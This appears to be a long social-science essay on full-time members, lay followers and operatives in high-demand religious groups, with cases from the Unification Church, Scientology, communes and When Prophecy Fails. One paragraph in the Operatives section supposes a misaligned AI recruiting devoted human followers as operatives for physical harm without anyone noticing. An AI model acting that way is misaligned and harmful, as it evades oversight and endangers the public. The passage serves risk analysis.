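# Full-time members and lay followers in high-demand religious groups

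## Full-time members, lay followers and how they are compared

High-demand religious groups ask their members for a great deal of time, money or obedience, or require them to keep largely apart from outsiders. The American branch of the Unification Church, a movement from Korea, was an example in the early 1960s. Its converts typically lived together in rented houses and flats, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common treasury and spent their spare time recruiting, as Lofland and Stark (1965) described in *Becoming a World-Saver*. The term applies to any group that makes such demands, including a strict monastery, regardless of whether its doctrine is true or the group is harmful.

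Many of these groups have both full-time members and lay followers. Full-time members work for the group as their main occupation, and usually live in its housing and on its support. Lay followers belong or believe while keeping an outside home, job or income. The missionary who led the American Unification Church was a full-time member, because the other converts' wages supported her. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) quotes a lay follower, a nurse who chanted with Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan, while keeping her job and raising a teenage son.

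Full-time members and lay followers can be compared by how long they stay, what risks they take and which orders they obey. They may differ because different people entered or remained in each role (a selection effect), or because the role changed them (a treatment effect). For example, someone who gives up a career after moving into a commune may have been ready to do so before moving in or may have become ready there, and the evidence rarely shows which.

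Full-time members are also called the cadre, from the French for "frame." Armies used the word for the permanent officers around whom a regiment could be filled out with recruits, and communist parties later adopted it. In a passage that Alpha History reprints, Lenin called for revolutionary organizations made up first of professional revolutionaries, separate from the unions in which workers fought their employers. *The Organizational Weapon* (Selznick, 1960; first published in 1952) analyzed how communist parties used such a core and the "front" organizations around it. In his *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, the sociologist Herbert Blumer summarized the core as an elite of reliable agents whom the party trained, cut off psychologically from outsiders and forbade to dispute its aims, so that leaders could deploy them at will. His one complaint was that Selznick paid too little attention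 to the many times the strategy failed, a shortcoming shared by much later writing on religious cadres.

### Verbal and total converts

Lofland and Stark brought this vocabulary into the study of conversion and credited Selznick with the phrase "deployable agent." They observed the American Unification Church as participants from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less closely for another year. They also interviewed converts, relatives, workmates, employers and clergymen. By mid-1963 they had counted 21 converts and had full information on 15 of them.

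Lofland and Stark needed a test for who counted as a convert. Professing the doctrine was not enough, because core members thought several people who did so were insincere. But requiring time, energy and money as proof would have excluded four people who did nothing for the group but whom every core member accepted as sincere. Lofland and Stark therefore distinguished verbal converts, who professed belief but took no active part, from total converts, who showed their commitment in deeds.

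They then set out seven conditions that work like a funnel, each narrowing the pool of possible converts. Three of them concern the person before any contact with the group:

1. The person feels acute and lasting tension.
2. The person understands problems in religious terms, where others might turn to psychiatry or politics.
3. The person has become a religious seeker, dissatisfied with the churches and looking for something else.

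The other four concern the encounter itself:

4. The person meets the group at a turning point, such as a failed business or an abandoned degree.
5. The person forms an emotional bond with a member, or already has one.
6. Ties to outsiders are absent, or too weak to pull the other way.
7. The person interacts intensively with members.

Six conditions are enough for verbal conversion. The believer must also meet a seventh to become a deployable agent, someone the group can send wherever it wants to do whatever it wants.

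They defined intensive interaction as daily and even hourly access to total converts, which implied living close by. Their best evidence is change in the same people over time. Five people in the Pacific Northwest had professed belief for many months without doing much about it. Then the missionary moved into the home of two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others, and all five came to commit themselves fully to the movement. Another woman kept her private apartment through some eleven months of pressure. She went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication within two months of moving into the group's house, and later returned to Germany as a missionary.

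Neither story rules out selection, though both look like treatment effects. A person who agrees to move in has already conceded something, and four inactive believers are a very small comparison group.

Most of these total converts had outside jobs, which complicates treating them as full-time members. The group housed them and directed their spare time, but other employers paid them. In other groups, too, some committed members work elsewhere. *Scientology's Recruitment Policies Targeting Celebrities* (2020) describes how Scientology gives intensive training to entertainers and athletes with careers of their own, then uses them as deployable agents to win over others.

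Snow and Phillips tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu in America. Snow had spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert, and they examined a random sample of 504 testimonies that its newspaper printed between 1966 and 1974. They found little support for most of the conditions. The converts recalled about three troubles each on average, but ordinary Americans reported similar ones in surveys. Several converts also said they had discovered their misery only after they began to chant, including one young man who had previously thought himself "pretty cool". Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion may produce the tension that converts remember.

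In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) then compared the model with ten case studies, including the original one. The percentages below for Nichiren Shoshu are based on the 330 testimonies that gave the relevant details.

| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu (Snow and Phillips) | Ten groups (Greil and Rudy) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tension | Often recalled, perhaps in hindsight | Set aside as too weak a concept |
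| Religious view of problems | 22% | Set aside as too weak a concept |
| Religious seeking | 22% | 6 of 10 |
| Turning point | 72% mention a possible one | Set aside as too weak a concept |
| Bond with a member | 82% came through friends or relatives | 8 of 10 |
| Weak outside ties | Unnecessary; some outside ties grew stronger | 6 of 10 |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | 10 of 10 |

The count of ten out of ten is generous, since Greil and Rudy's tabulation records no evidence on interaction among the Mormons. It also includes a UFO group whose members had little to do with one another, on the grounds that its leaders demanded a very high level of commitment. A more serious problem, which Greil and Rudy acknowledge, is that these studies treat each group as a single unit. About 25 percent of Divine Light Mission's members lived communally, so a single result for the whole group hides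 the difference between them and the other members.

Still, the seventh condition, intensive interaction, has held up better than the others, and Nichiren Shoshu shows that it does not require a commune. The movement held discussion meetings four evenings a week. A junior leader visited each newcomer at home, coached the chanting and took the newcomer out recruiting. Core members gave the movement all their leisure time. Although these people were lay followers by occupation, many were nearly as committed as Lofland and Stark's total converts.

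It is harder to say whether the interaction causes the commitment. The testimonies come from people who stayed, and neither research team followed matched newcomers who had the same contact but left. Greil and Rudy do report a 1980 study by Galanter of people who attended a Unification Church workshop. Those who considered membership but did not join had more outside affiliations than those who joined. This difference looks like selection, and later writers have built formal models of how strict demands filter a group's membership.

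### Clients, followers and deployable agents

Scientology sells courses and a form of counseling called auditing, and many people first meet it as customers. *The Road to Total Freedom* (Wallis, 1976) draws on more than eighty interviews with members and former members to describe how people move from client to follower to deployable agent. Clients arrive with a private purpose, such as relief from loneliness or illness, and buy a cheap introductory course. Because almost anyone may enter, the organization has to shape people after they join. Each course leads to another, and clients become followers when their original purpose is replaced by one that only Scientology defines and supplies, such as the state its members call "clear." Followers become deployable agents when they see their own salvation as tied to the leaders' goals and will work for those goals by recruiting or staffing an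 office.

People move along this path for financial as well as religious reasons. Wallis found that in the early 1970s, people who trained to audit others paid nearly a third less to reach "clear" than those who only received auditing. People who could not pay could join the staff, working long hours for low pay in return for free or cheaper services. The typical contract ran for two and a half years, and anyone who broke it owed the full price of the training and auditing they had received. Such a debt is an exit cost, which is something a person loses by leaving. Other exit costs can include housing, a spouse, friends and hoped-for salvation. A staff member may therefore serve out the contract out of devotion or because they cannot afford to leave.

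Wallis's agents, like the total converts of the Unification Church, did not have to be full-time. Some followers handed out leaflets on the way home or recruited part-time for a commission.

### Operatives

Some groups have a third, much smaller layer of operatives, who knowingly carry out secret, illegal or dangerous tasks. Picturing them as the innermost ring of the full-time members is inaccurate.

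Full-time members mostly cook, clean, sell, recruit and do the bookkeeping, and leaders who plan a crime have good reason to tell few people about it. Wallis reports that Scientology's managers sometimes sent staff to distant towns to sell books after a normal day's work. These staff were thoroughly deployable, but their willingness to sell books is little evidence of whether they would have burgled an office.

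An operative may also be more useful outside the full-time membership. In Blumer's summary of communist practice, small concealed cadres worked inside unions, veterans' organizations and youth groups, sought official positions there, and used the legitimate duties of those positions as cover for conspiratorial work. A religious group's operative might likewise be a lay follower with the right job. Counting full-time members therefore gives no estimate of how many operatives a group has or could raise. The word "knowingly" also matters, because someone who delivers a parcel without knowing its contents has obeyed an instruction but has given no evidence of being willing to do harm.

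Operatives are also why writers on AI safety ask about small committed groups. They worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could plan and persuade through a screen but may still need people for some kinds of harm, to rent a building, receive a shipment or run laboratory equipment. If a handful of helpers would be enough, the size of an AI's following matters less than how often a devoted follower becomes a reliable operative, how long operatives last, and whether anyone around them notices. High-demand groups provide a long record of people making heavy sacrifices for a leader, sometimes one on another continent. The parallel is loose because human leaders could surround a recruit with other believers, while an AI would have to provide that company itself or find a substitute for it.

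### Observing tenure, risk and obedience

Tenure is the time a person spends in a layer, and belief can outlast it. In the group that Lofland and Stark observed, a newly married student tearfully quit, choosing his wife over the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and didn't lose the last of his belief until months later. Some of Wallis's interviewees had broken with Scientology's organization but still believed in auditing. The ideal study would follow everyone who joined in a given year and record separately when each person moved out, stopped working for the group and stopped believing. A survey of current members is a poor substitute because it leaves out people who quit after three months.

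Researchers have to judge risk tolerance by what people did. Two women among the early Unification converts deserted their husbands and children. A German immigrant wrote to his mother about his new faith, and she disowned him. All three lost a great deal, though he may not have foreseen his loss. A fair comparison of full-time members and lay followers also has to account for who had the opportunity to take risks. Lay followers may take fewer risks because nobody asks them to, and a full-time member who has already given up a career has less to lose from an arrest.

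Obedience is narrower than agreement because it means following an order to do something one would not otherwise have done. Evidence of it therefore has to include the order, the reluctance and the act. Wallis interviewed a man whose account includes all three. Scientology officials declared his wife a "suppressive person," an enemy of the movement, and told him to cut off contact with her. He did so at first, but the demand disturbed him and he went back to her. The officials then declared him suppressive as well. Taking part alone is weaker evidence of obedience. Greil and Rudy cite Robert Balch's research on the UFO group, whose active members persistently doubted what their leaders taught.

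### How the sources mislead

Official membership figures tend to be too high. Around 1980 Nichiren Shoshu claimed more than 200,000 adherents in the United States, while its newspaper had just over 55,000 monthly subscribers, according to Snow and Phillips. Neither number measures active membership, but the gap is wide. Inflated totals distort comparisons with full-time members because they include people who came a few times and left, which makes lay followers as a whole look less committed than they are.

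Testimony from former members has a different weakness. Many of Wallis's informants were openly hostile to Scientology, and J. L. Simmons, a sociologist and Scientologist, criticized Wallis's book for unsound sampling. Wallis replied that an informant's hostility means only that the information may be biased, and that he could check it against other informants and documents. Such checks often succeed on plain facts. In *Addition to Chapter 5*, a supplement to a memoir, a former member recalls signing a two-and-a-half-year staff contract, the term Wallis gives as typical. Greil and Rudy would trust a convert's memory of events more than a memory of motives or feelings. The same caution applies to leavers, who may remember membership as captivity just as converts may remember their old lives as misery.

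The idea of captivity once had legal consequences, because some American courts accepted arguments that new religions coerced people into joining. Scholars and professional bodies objected. *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)*, which defends the word "brainwashing," dates the main academic fight over it to the 1980s and early 1990s. Much of the dispute was about whether members differed from other people because of who joined (selection) or because of what the group did to them (treatment), though it was argued in other terms. Research from those years needs to be read with the author's side in mind.

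Researchers who study a group with its cooperation gain access but give up some control over what they publish. An official of the Guardian's Office, the Scientology department that dealt with critics, arranged for Wallis to interview students and staff at the movement's English headquarters. Wallis showed the church his manuscript and negotiated over it for months, partly because he feared a libel suit and partly because he felt a duty to the people he had studied. He changed a statement that its founder was "obsessed" with communism to "preoccupied," deleted a comparison with the Nazi party and the SS, and printed Simmons's attack as an appendix. Wallis was unusually open about this process, and readers of other cooperative studies may have no way of knowing what was removed.

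Groups known mainly because they ended in crime are the hardest to use as evidence. Investigators and courts can establish in detail who gave an order and who carried it out, often better than a sociologist could. But these groups are known because somebody obeyed. Police have little reason to look for members who made an excuse and stayed home, and there is no trial of an equally strict group whose leader never gave such an order.

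## Why strict demands leave a small and committed core

Strict demands may leave a group with committed members by driving everyone else away or by changing the people who stay. Much of the evidence comes from communes, which have a fixed location, a founding date and usually an end date, so researchers can compare a commune's rules with how long it lasted.

### Communes that lasted

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied why a few nineteenth-century American communes survived for generations when most broke up quickly. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968) and a book that followed in 1972, she argued that three things hold people in a group: what they would lose by leaving, their attachment to other members, and their acceptance of the group's authority. Each develops through two processes, one that detaches a person from their old life and another that attaches them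 to the new one.

| What holds the member | Loosening the old life | Tying the member to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | Sacrifice: giving up something valued, such as alcohol or sex | Investment: handing over property or labor for good |
| Ties to people | Renunciation: cutting back on outsiders, and sometimes on spouse and family | Communion: shared work, meals, ritual and property |
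| Acceptance of authority | Mortification: confession, criticism, loss of a private identity | Transcendence: a sense of belonging to something larger and wiser than oneself |

The Shakers required celibacy and confession. The Harmony Society, a German religious colony, burned its record of what each family had contributed so that nobody could ask for their contributions back. In the Oneida Community in New York, members sat in silence while others criticized their faults.

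Kanter compared 30 communes and counted those that lasted at least 25 years as successful. Nine did, and the practices in the table generally distinguished them from the other 21. *The Value of Community* (2017) criticizes the cutoff for making longevity the only measure of success.

Thirty cases are too few to separate the effects of these practices from those of religion. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* that all of the communes that lasted 25 years were religious, although Kanter played down religion's role. They also cite a 1973 study of 143 communes in which 63 percent of the religious ones reached ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. Any practice common in religious communes, such as celibacy or hymn singing, would therefore appear to help communes survive, even if it had no effect. The results may also overstate the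 practices' effects because communes that lasted longer had more time to adopt them and leave records of them.

A commune can last a century even if most of its recruits leave within a year, as long as enough new ones arrive.

Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested costly signaling theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*. The theory holds that a burdensome requirement works as proof of commitment, because someone who plans to live off other people's labor won't find it worth meeting. They counted the restrictions and rituals each commune imposed, on matters such as food, dress, property, sex and contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. The more a religious commune demanded, the longer it tended to last, even after allowing for its size, income and founding date, but secular communes that demanded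 more did not last longer.

The result for secular communes fits the theory poorly. Giving up coffee should be about as hard for a socialist as for a Shaker, so if only the difficulty of a demand mattered, secular communes should have benefited too. Sosis and Bressler claimed support for only some aspects of the theory. Perhaps members accept a demand more willingly when they think it comes from God rather than from other people.

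Modern communes give weaker support still. Bader and colleagues traced 454 American communes from a 1995 directory to see which ones still existed in 2000. Eighty-five had disbanded. In a simple comparison 86 percent of religious communes survived and 78 percent of the others. But when the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other features, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nor did joining fees, income sharing or a rural location, which are rough measures of how much a commune asks. The things that mattered were more mundane. A commune that owned its land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving, and each doubling of its population raised the odds by roughly 39 percent. (The article gives 60 percent for each 1 percent rise in population, which misreads a logarithmic scale.)

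Bader and colleagues' conclusion that almost all earlier researchers had been wrong about religion is too strong. Missing answers cut their main analysis to 233 communes, and the estimate for religion was still positive, at about one and a half times the odds, but too imprecise to rule out chance. The directory also left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, and listed only nonviolent groups that let members leave. Those rules excluded many of the strictest groups, where one would most expect strictness to make a difference.

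According to *The Success of American Communes*, Hugh Gardner found in 1978 that the more successful of the new communes required greater commitment, measured by an index that included time, money and abstinence. But Bader and colleagues cite the same work as finding that communal sharing shortened a commune's life. "Strictness" seems to cover several demands that may not all have the same effect.

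According to Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, Kanter divided the communes of the 1960s and 1970s into "retreat" communes, whose members mainly wanted to escape society, and "service" communes, whose members hoped to improve it. Service communes chose their members and projects more carefully and kept people's commitment for much longer. They may have lasted because of whom they admitted rather than anything that happened afterward.

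### Iannaccone's model of strictness

In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone published a model in which sensible people join groups that make strange demands. It assumes no special religious motive and no manipulation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A member's satisfaction depends on ordinary life outside the group, on the member's own participation, and on the quality of the group. Quality rises with the average participation of everyone else. A hymn is better when the whole room sings.
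2. Each person therefore benefits from other people's effort, and has a reason to contribute less than would be best for all. Some people will enjoy the singing and never help to stack the chairs. Economists call them free riders.
3. Leaders would like to reward effort directly, but they can't measure enthusiasm.
4. They can see whether someone wears a robe, refuses a drink or turns down a job. So they forbid some outside activities, or require a habit that makes outsiders keep their distance.
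5. This costs little to people who wanted a great deal from the group and few things from outside it. It costs the half-hearted more than they get back, so they leave or never join.
6. The people who remain now get less out of ordinary life, and they shift some of their time to the group.
7. Average participation rises, and the members can end up happier on balance than they were without the rule. Beyond some point, though, a further demand costs even devoted members more than it brings them, and the group empties.

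Strict demands lead half-hearted members to leave, which is a selection effect. They also lead the members who stay to spend more of their time on the group. This is a mild treatment effect, because these members' options have changed but their tastes have not.

Strict demands can raise the average contribution to a group while lowering the total. In a group of 100, for example, 20 devoted members might each give 10 hours a week and 80 casual members 1 hour each, for a total of 280 hours and an average of 2.8. If the leader then requires members to wear a robe in public and only the devoted stay, the average rises to 10 hours but the total falls to 200. The remaining 20 would each have to give 14 hours to restore the original total.

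Whether the leader should require the robe depends on what the group needs. An intense prayer meeting needs a high average number of hours per member, while filling a hall or handing out leaflets needs a high total. A leader who wants both can require the robe only of an inner circle and exempt the other 80 members. The group then keeps all 280 hours, and the inner circle can hold its own meetings, where members average 10 hours each. This works only if the casual members stay out of those meetings, since their presence would pull the average there back toward 2.8.

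Full-time membership is a strict demand, like having to wear a robe, but it requires much more of members. Someone who quits a job can give 60 hours a week but then needs food and a bed, which lay followers with wages can pay for. A large lay following may therefore make a full-time core affordable.

Layers of membership may also help explain a known gap in the model. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, observes that the model accounts well for strict sects but less well for groups that ask for moderate sacrifice, as many congregations do. Some of these groups may be mixtures of members who give a lot and members who give little. In the example above, the 100 members average 2.8 hours, so a survey would suggest a moderately demanding group even though no member gives a moderate amount.

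The model has more trouble explaining who joins. If strict groups appeal most to people with little to lose outside, their recruits should have poor prospects. Yet *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of excerpts from the research, quotes a 2003 survey in which Iannaccone himself described the typical convert of the 1970s as young, healthy, college-educated and from a comfortable suburban home. Psychologists had looked for unusual rates of neurosis or authoritarian personality among converts and failed to find them. One possible explanation is that a student of twenty has good prospects but few obligations, and so gives up little by trying a commune for a year. Staying means giving up more once classmates start careers. If so, the demands filter people partly by their stage of life, and some will leave when that stage ends, whatever they believe.

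### How many people can keep a secret

A core of reliable members is also useful for work that one disloyal member could ruin. The economist Eli Berman made this central to his account of religious militias, *Radical, Religious, and Violent* (Berman, 2009). He asked why the Taliban were so much more resilient than other rebels who shared their theology, and attributed their resilience to the kind of mutual aid that communes practice.

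The argument starts from what Berman calls the "defection constraint," which Qantara's *Religious Fanatics as Rational Actors* describes as the Achilles heel of militant groups. A secret operation fails if one participant betrays it. The more valuable the target, the more an enemy will pay for a warning, so an organization can attempt only operations that no participant would choose to betray. If its members are unreliable, it is limited to small operations.

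A religious community that runs its own schools, clinics and charity has already had to keep out people who would take the aid and do none of the work, which is a milder form of this problem. It has done so with strict demands of the kind Iannaccone described. Berman wrote in his essay for Rorotoko that when some members turn to violence, leaders can recruit from people whose loyalty they have tested and whose conduct they can watch. Those people also have more to lose. Harford (2010), in *Tried and tested ways to woo a half-hearted terrorist*, gives the example of a Taliban member who runs off with a truck of smuggled goods or an American payoff. Without a secular education or friends outside, he has few places to go with the money.

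As evidence, Berman compared groups that provide social services with groups that don't. Hamas, Hezbollah, the Mahdi Army in Iraq and the Taliban all had service networks and were much more effective at violence than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which shared the theology of some of them but had no such network. Berman and Laitin (2008) reported in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* that data on the lethality of attacks in the Middle East supported the same account.

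The comparison between Hamas and Islamic Jihad is useful because the two groups share a religion and roughly the same conflict. But an organization that can run clinics probably has more money, recruits and territory than one that can't, and any of these could make it deadlier. Harford was also puzzled that Berman paid so little attention to all his violent groups being Islamic. Lethality is also an indirect measure of loyalty. Counting the plots that insiders gave away would measure it directly, but armies and police forces have reasons not to publish those figures.

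The reasoning behind the constraint is easier to defend than the evidence for it. Suppose each participant stays loyal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n participants keep the secret is then p to the power n. If p is 0.99, the chance is 0.89 for 12 people but only 0.13 for 200. If p is 0.90, it is only 0.28 even for 12 people. For 200 people to have the same 0.89 chance of keeping the secret, each would have to be loyal with probability 0.9994.

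The chance that everyone keeps quiet falls over time, as it does with more people. If each person has a 0.99 chance of keeping quiet for one year, the chance that 12 people all keep quiet for five years is about 0.55.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because members of a close group share friends, leaders and rumors. This hardly matters for a small cell. Even in the worst case, where no two people would ever defect on the same occasion and each adds a full 1 percent of risk, twelve people would keep the secret with probability 0.88 instead of 0.89. It can matter a great deal for a large group. If 200 members are all loyal 99 times in 100, and the other time some shock, such as the leader's disgrace, turns all of them at once, the chance of keeping the secret is 0.99 instead of 0.13, although each person is exactly as loyal as before.

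A more serious objection is that p falls as n grows. A leader who needs 12 people can choose the 12 most reliable, but one who needs 200 has to accept less reliable people. Even one bad choice matters a lot. If eleven people each keep the secret with probability 0.99 and a twelfth with probability 0.50, the chance that all twelve keep it is 0.45. Arrests also lower p, since a suspect who expects somebody else to confess has a reason to confess first.

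Leaders of real plots can also divide the work so that few people know enough to ruin it, and a betrayal does no harm if the police don't believe it. The formula helps explain why leaders keep secret work to small numbers, but it can't reliably forecast the outcome of any given plot.

### Selection, treatment and the cost of leaving

Veterans of a strict group are usually more committed than newcomers. Attrition alone can produce this pattern, even if membership makes no one more committed. Suppose 1,000 people join in one year. Half are restless and leave at a rate of 50 percent a year, the other half are steady and leave at 5 percent a year, and nobody changes type.

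| End of year | Members left | Share who left that year | Steady members as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 725 | 28% | 66% |
| 2 | 576 | 21% | 78% |
| 3 | 491 | 15% | 87% |
| 4 | 439 | 11% | 93% |
| 5 | 403 | 8% | 96% |

After five years, only about 16 of the 500 restless members remain, compared with 387 of the steady ones. An observer who saw only the totals would find that the risk of leaving fell every year, and might credit the sermons for the decline. In interviews, nearly all the remaining members would seem suited to the life, because they were suited to it from the start.

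The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki gave a different account of why people stay. In a 1998 paper on exit-cost analysis, he argued that researchers should study "brainwashing" as a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them. On this view, a group can work on a committed member until leaving seems unbearable, apart from any loss of housing or income. High drop-out among newcomers, such as the Unification Church saw at its workshops, doesn't refute this, because the theory concerns the few who stay long enough to be worth the effort. The word "brainwashing" made the paper contentious, as it later did in the dispute over Scientology's discipline program, but readers can assess Zablocki's claim about the difficulty of leaving without using the word.

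Some of these exit costs arise without manipulation. In a summary for CREST, a British center for research on security threats, a researcher who spent nearly two decades on minority religions describes how they build up over a "cult career" as members settle down inside the group and lose touch with people outside it. Even large exit costs don't stop everyone from leaving, and most groups still have high turnover. The researcher thinks "brainwashing" is sometimes a fair metaphor for the core members, who make a career of belonging and come to see everything through the group's beliefs.

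The table above fits Zablocki's account as well as it fits selection. If all 1,000 recruits had been identical, and growing exit costs had cut everyone's risk of leaving from 28 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the fifth, the number of members left in each row would be unchanged. Counts of who stayed therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would look for a change in exit costs that members didn't choose. For example, a court might require a commune to start returning people's property when they leave. Many veterans would then leave if exit costs had been keeping them there, but hardly any would if selection alone explained why they had stayed.

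Zablocki's earlier research on communes comes a little closer to a test because it compared individuals. Bader and colleagues quote his 1980 finding that the strongest single predictor of leaving was how much love a person received from other members. The more often other members named someone as an object of love, the less likely that person was to leave. The group's affection may keep people from leaving, but lovable people may also suit communal life better, and people close to leaving may already have become harder to love.

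The two accounts have different consequences for secrecy. A member who stays only because she would lose too much by leaving may be loyal just until a better offer comes along. Immunity, money and a new place to live would remove what was holding her. Harford drew a similar lesson from Berman's book, which was to give potential terrorists attractive alternatives. A group that is hard to leave can therefore keep members for a long time and still have a number who would talk if anyone made it safe.

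### When prophecy fails

Failed predictions ought to be a good test of how firmly the core believes. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter tried to run that test in 1954 and published the result in 1956 as *When Prophecy Fails*, which became one of the most famous studies in social psychology.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had told her in messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. Laughead lost his job that December for promoting the prophecy.

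The three psychologists joined the group under false pretenses, along with several paid observers. They expected people who had given up a great deal for a belief, and who had fellow believers around them, to keep the belief after it failed and try harder to convert others. New converts would make the belief seem sounder and relieve the discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

No saucer came, and early on December 21 Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters began to telephone them. According to the book, Martin and the Laugheads kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken and lasting," while the people at Martin's house who gave up the belief altogether had been only lightly committed. If that was right, heavily committed people could keep believing despite almost any evidence.

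In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with recently unsealed notes by Festinger and his fellow researchers, and with UFO magazines of the period. He concluded that the book's central claims were false and that the researchers knew it.

Kelly found plenty of recruiting before the predicted flood, which undercuts the supposed surge afterward. By April 1954, Martin was reporting orders from aliens to spread the word. A magazine printed Laughead's August announcement in September, although the book says that apparently nobody published it. Martin clashed with the police over her efforts to convert high school students. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing." An observer who visited on Christmas Day, after the date had passed, saw little or no recruiting.

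The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers believed Riecken was spiritually important and called him Brother Henry, and he played along. On the night itself he pressed members to admit the failure, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said his faith was wavering and asked for help, and Laughead answered with a speech that included the lines "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt." The lines illustrate exit costs vividly, but Laughead said them to comfort a man who was only pretending to need it. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the canceled flood.

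The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later took the name Sister Thedra and taught new students for decades. In the 24 volumes of her teachings that followers compiled, she neither defends the prediction nor promotes the message that replaced it.

Kelly's case against the claimed surge in recruiting is strong, but his case that belief collapsed is more mixed. Laughead suggested to the same editor that "it was our spirits that were lifted," which Kelly treats as backing down. It could equally be a reinterpretation that protects the belief, much as Festinger and his colleagues would have expected. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads ever formally recanted, and the book says they waited for another saucer in May 1955. The prophecy's absence from later writings shows that Martin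 stopped promoting it, but people often stop mentioning an embarrassment while keeping the beliefs that led to it.

Most other groups have not shown the pattern. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group in which a failed prediction of the apocalypse reduced membership, conviction and enthusiasm, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses that found less recruiting after failed dates. He also counts a 1962 study of Pentecostals by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden as a failure to replicate, though they reported that members kept their faith but didn't try to convert anyone. Some scholars of religion argued that groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly says their reviews draw mainly on groups that survived, because a group that fell apart in a week leaves little to study. He found that of five groups one influential review listed as surviving, two had disintegrated at once and a third had lost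 many of its members.

In his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the idea that a setback drives out a group's moderates and leaves the fanatics in charge. The re-examination matters here because, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, the essay relied on the book. But the idea doesn't depend on Martin's group, because selection alone can raise a group's average commitment. Suppose the group of 100 described earlier loses 70 of its 80 casual members and 5 of its 20 devoted ones after a failed prophecy. The 25 who remain give an average of 6.4 hours, up from 2.8 for the original group, although nobody has become more devoted and the total has fallen from 280 hours to 160. Real groups may not lose people in those proportions, and Martin's group lost nearly everyone.

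The exceptions were Martin and the Laugheads, who had given up the most. They kept believing in alien messages and continued to study them together in Latin America after the other members had left the group.

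## Mobile fundraising teams and home members in the Unification Church

When Lofland and Stark studied the American Unification Church in the early 1960s, it had about twenty converts, and most of them had outside jobs. Ten years later, its members were living in vans and selling flowers on the street. By the 1990s, most Western members had their own homes again, and few worked for the church full-time. Sun Myung Moon, the Korean evangelist whom members regarded as the Messiah, led the church throughout. This continuity makes the church a useful case for studying the effects of the full-time role, although the members also grew older.

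*Turning Points* (1999), by the church historian Michael Mickler, dates the first change to Moon's speaking tours across America between 1972 and 1974. Until then, many members had given the movement only their spare time. The tours needed people to travel ahead and gather crowds, and the church began to require full-time commitment. Its American president reported almost 3,000 members at the end of 1974, up from fewer than 300 three years earlier.

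Some of the new members were missionaries from overseas. Hendricks, a former president of the American church, estimates in *Evangelical, Congregational and Blessed* that 200 to 300 arrived in those years. Hendricks also counts 300 "full-time church workers" in 1971. Mickler gives the same total but says that many members still had jobs, so Hendricks may be using "full-time" for anyone who was thoroughly committed. If so, the number of people whose main occupation was church work grew even faster than the totals suggest.

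### Life on a mobile fundraising team

A mobile fundraising team was a small group of members with a van. They sold flowers, candles or candy in streets, shops and parking lots, sometimes for sixteen hours a day or more, according to *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018). Western converts were disproportionately young, white, well educated and middle-class. One team member, whose diary appears in the Family Federation's *A Moment with Maurice*, was amazed to learn that a teammate had given up a career as an artist, with gallery shows and a patron, to sell candy.

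The best description of the routine comes from Phillips, a member who approved of it. In *My leaders on MFT often used methods not unlike the Zen master*, he recalls leading a team of eight others in Atlanta. After a phone call in broken English with his superior, titled "commander," he took the team to Denver by mistake. The commander said little, but each day he told Phillips to send another member to a different team, until only Phillips and the van were left. Then he ordered Phillips to drive to Nashville, which took three days.

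Phillips arrived at midnight and joined a new team, which drove through the night and dropped its members off in one small town after another. At about six in the morning the leader left him with a box of flowers and promised to be back around twelve. When nobody came at noon, Phillips decided the leader must have meant midnight. He sold flowers all day, then lay down to rest in the empty box. The next morning he bought candy at a grocery store and sold that. The van, which had broken down a hundred miles away, arrived after two that afternoon.

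Nobody watched Phillips for some 32 hours, and he could have used the money from his sales to leave by bus. He kept working, although groups like this one are often thought to depend on constant supervision. He came to see the hardships of those weeks as training in self-denial, and the church later gave him younger members to guide. The church also published his account in an anniversary history, so it is better evidence of the conduct that leaders admired than of how most fundraisers behaved when the van was late.

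Fundraisers had targets to meet. In a speech published by TPLegacy, Moon said he would not send members out as leaders unless they had averaged $80 a day for two weeks. In the Family Federation diary, a member recalls making around $200 a day when he was new, which he considered a high result. These figures fit Mickler's estimate, cited by Barker, that an American fundraiser could often average nearly $1,000 a week. They probably overstate what an ordinary seller made, since people remember good results and leaders could move poor sellers to other work.

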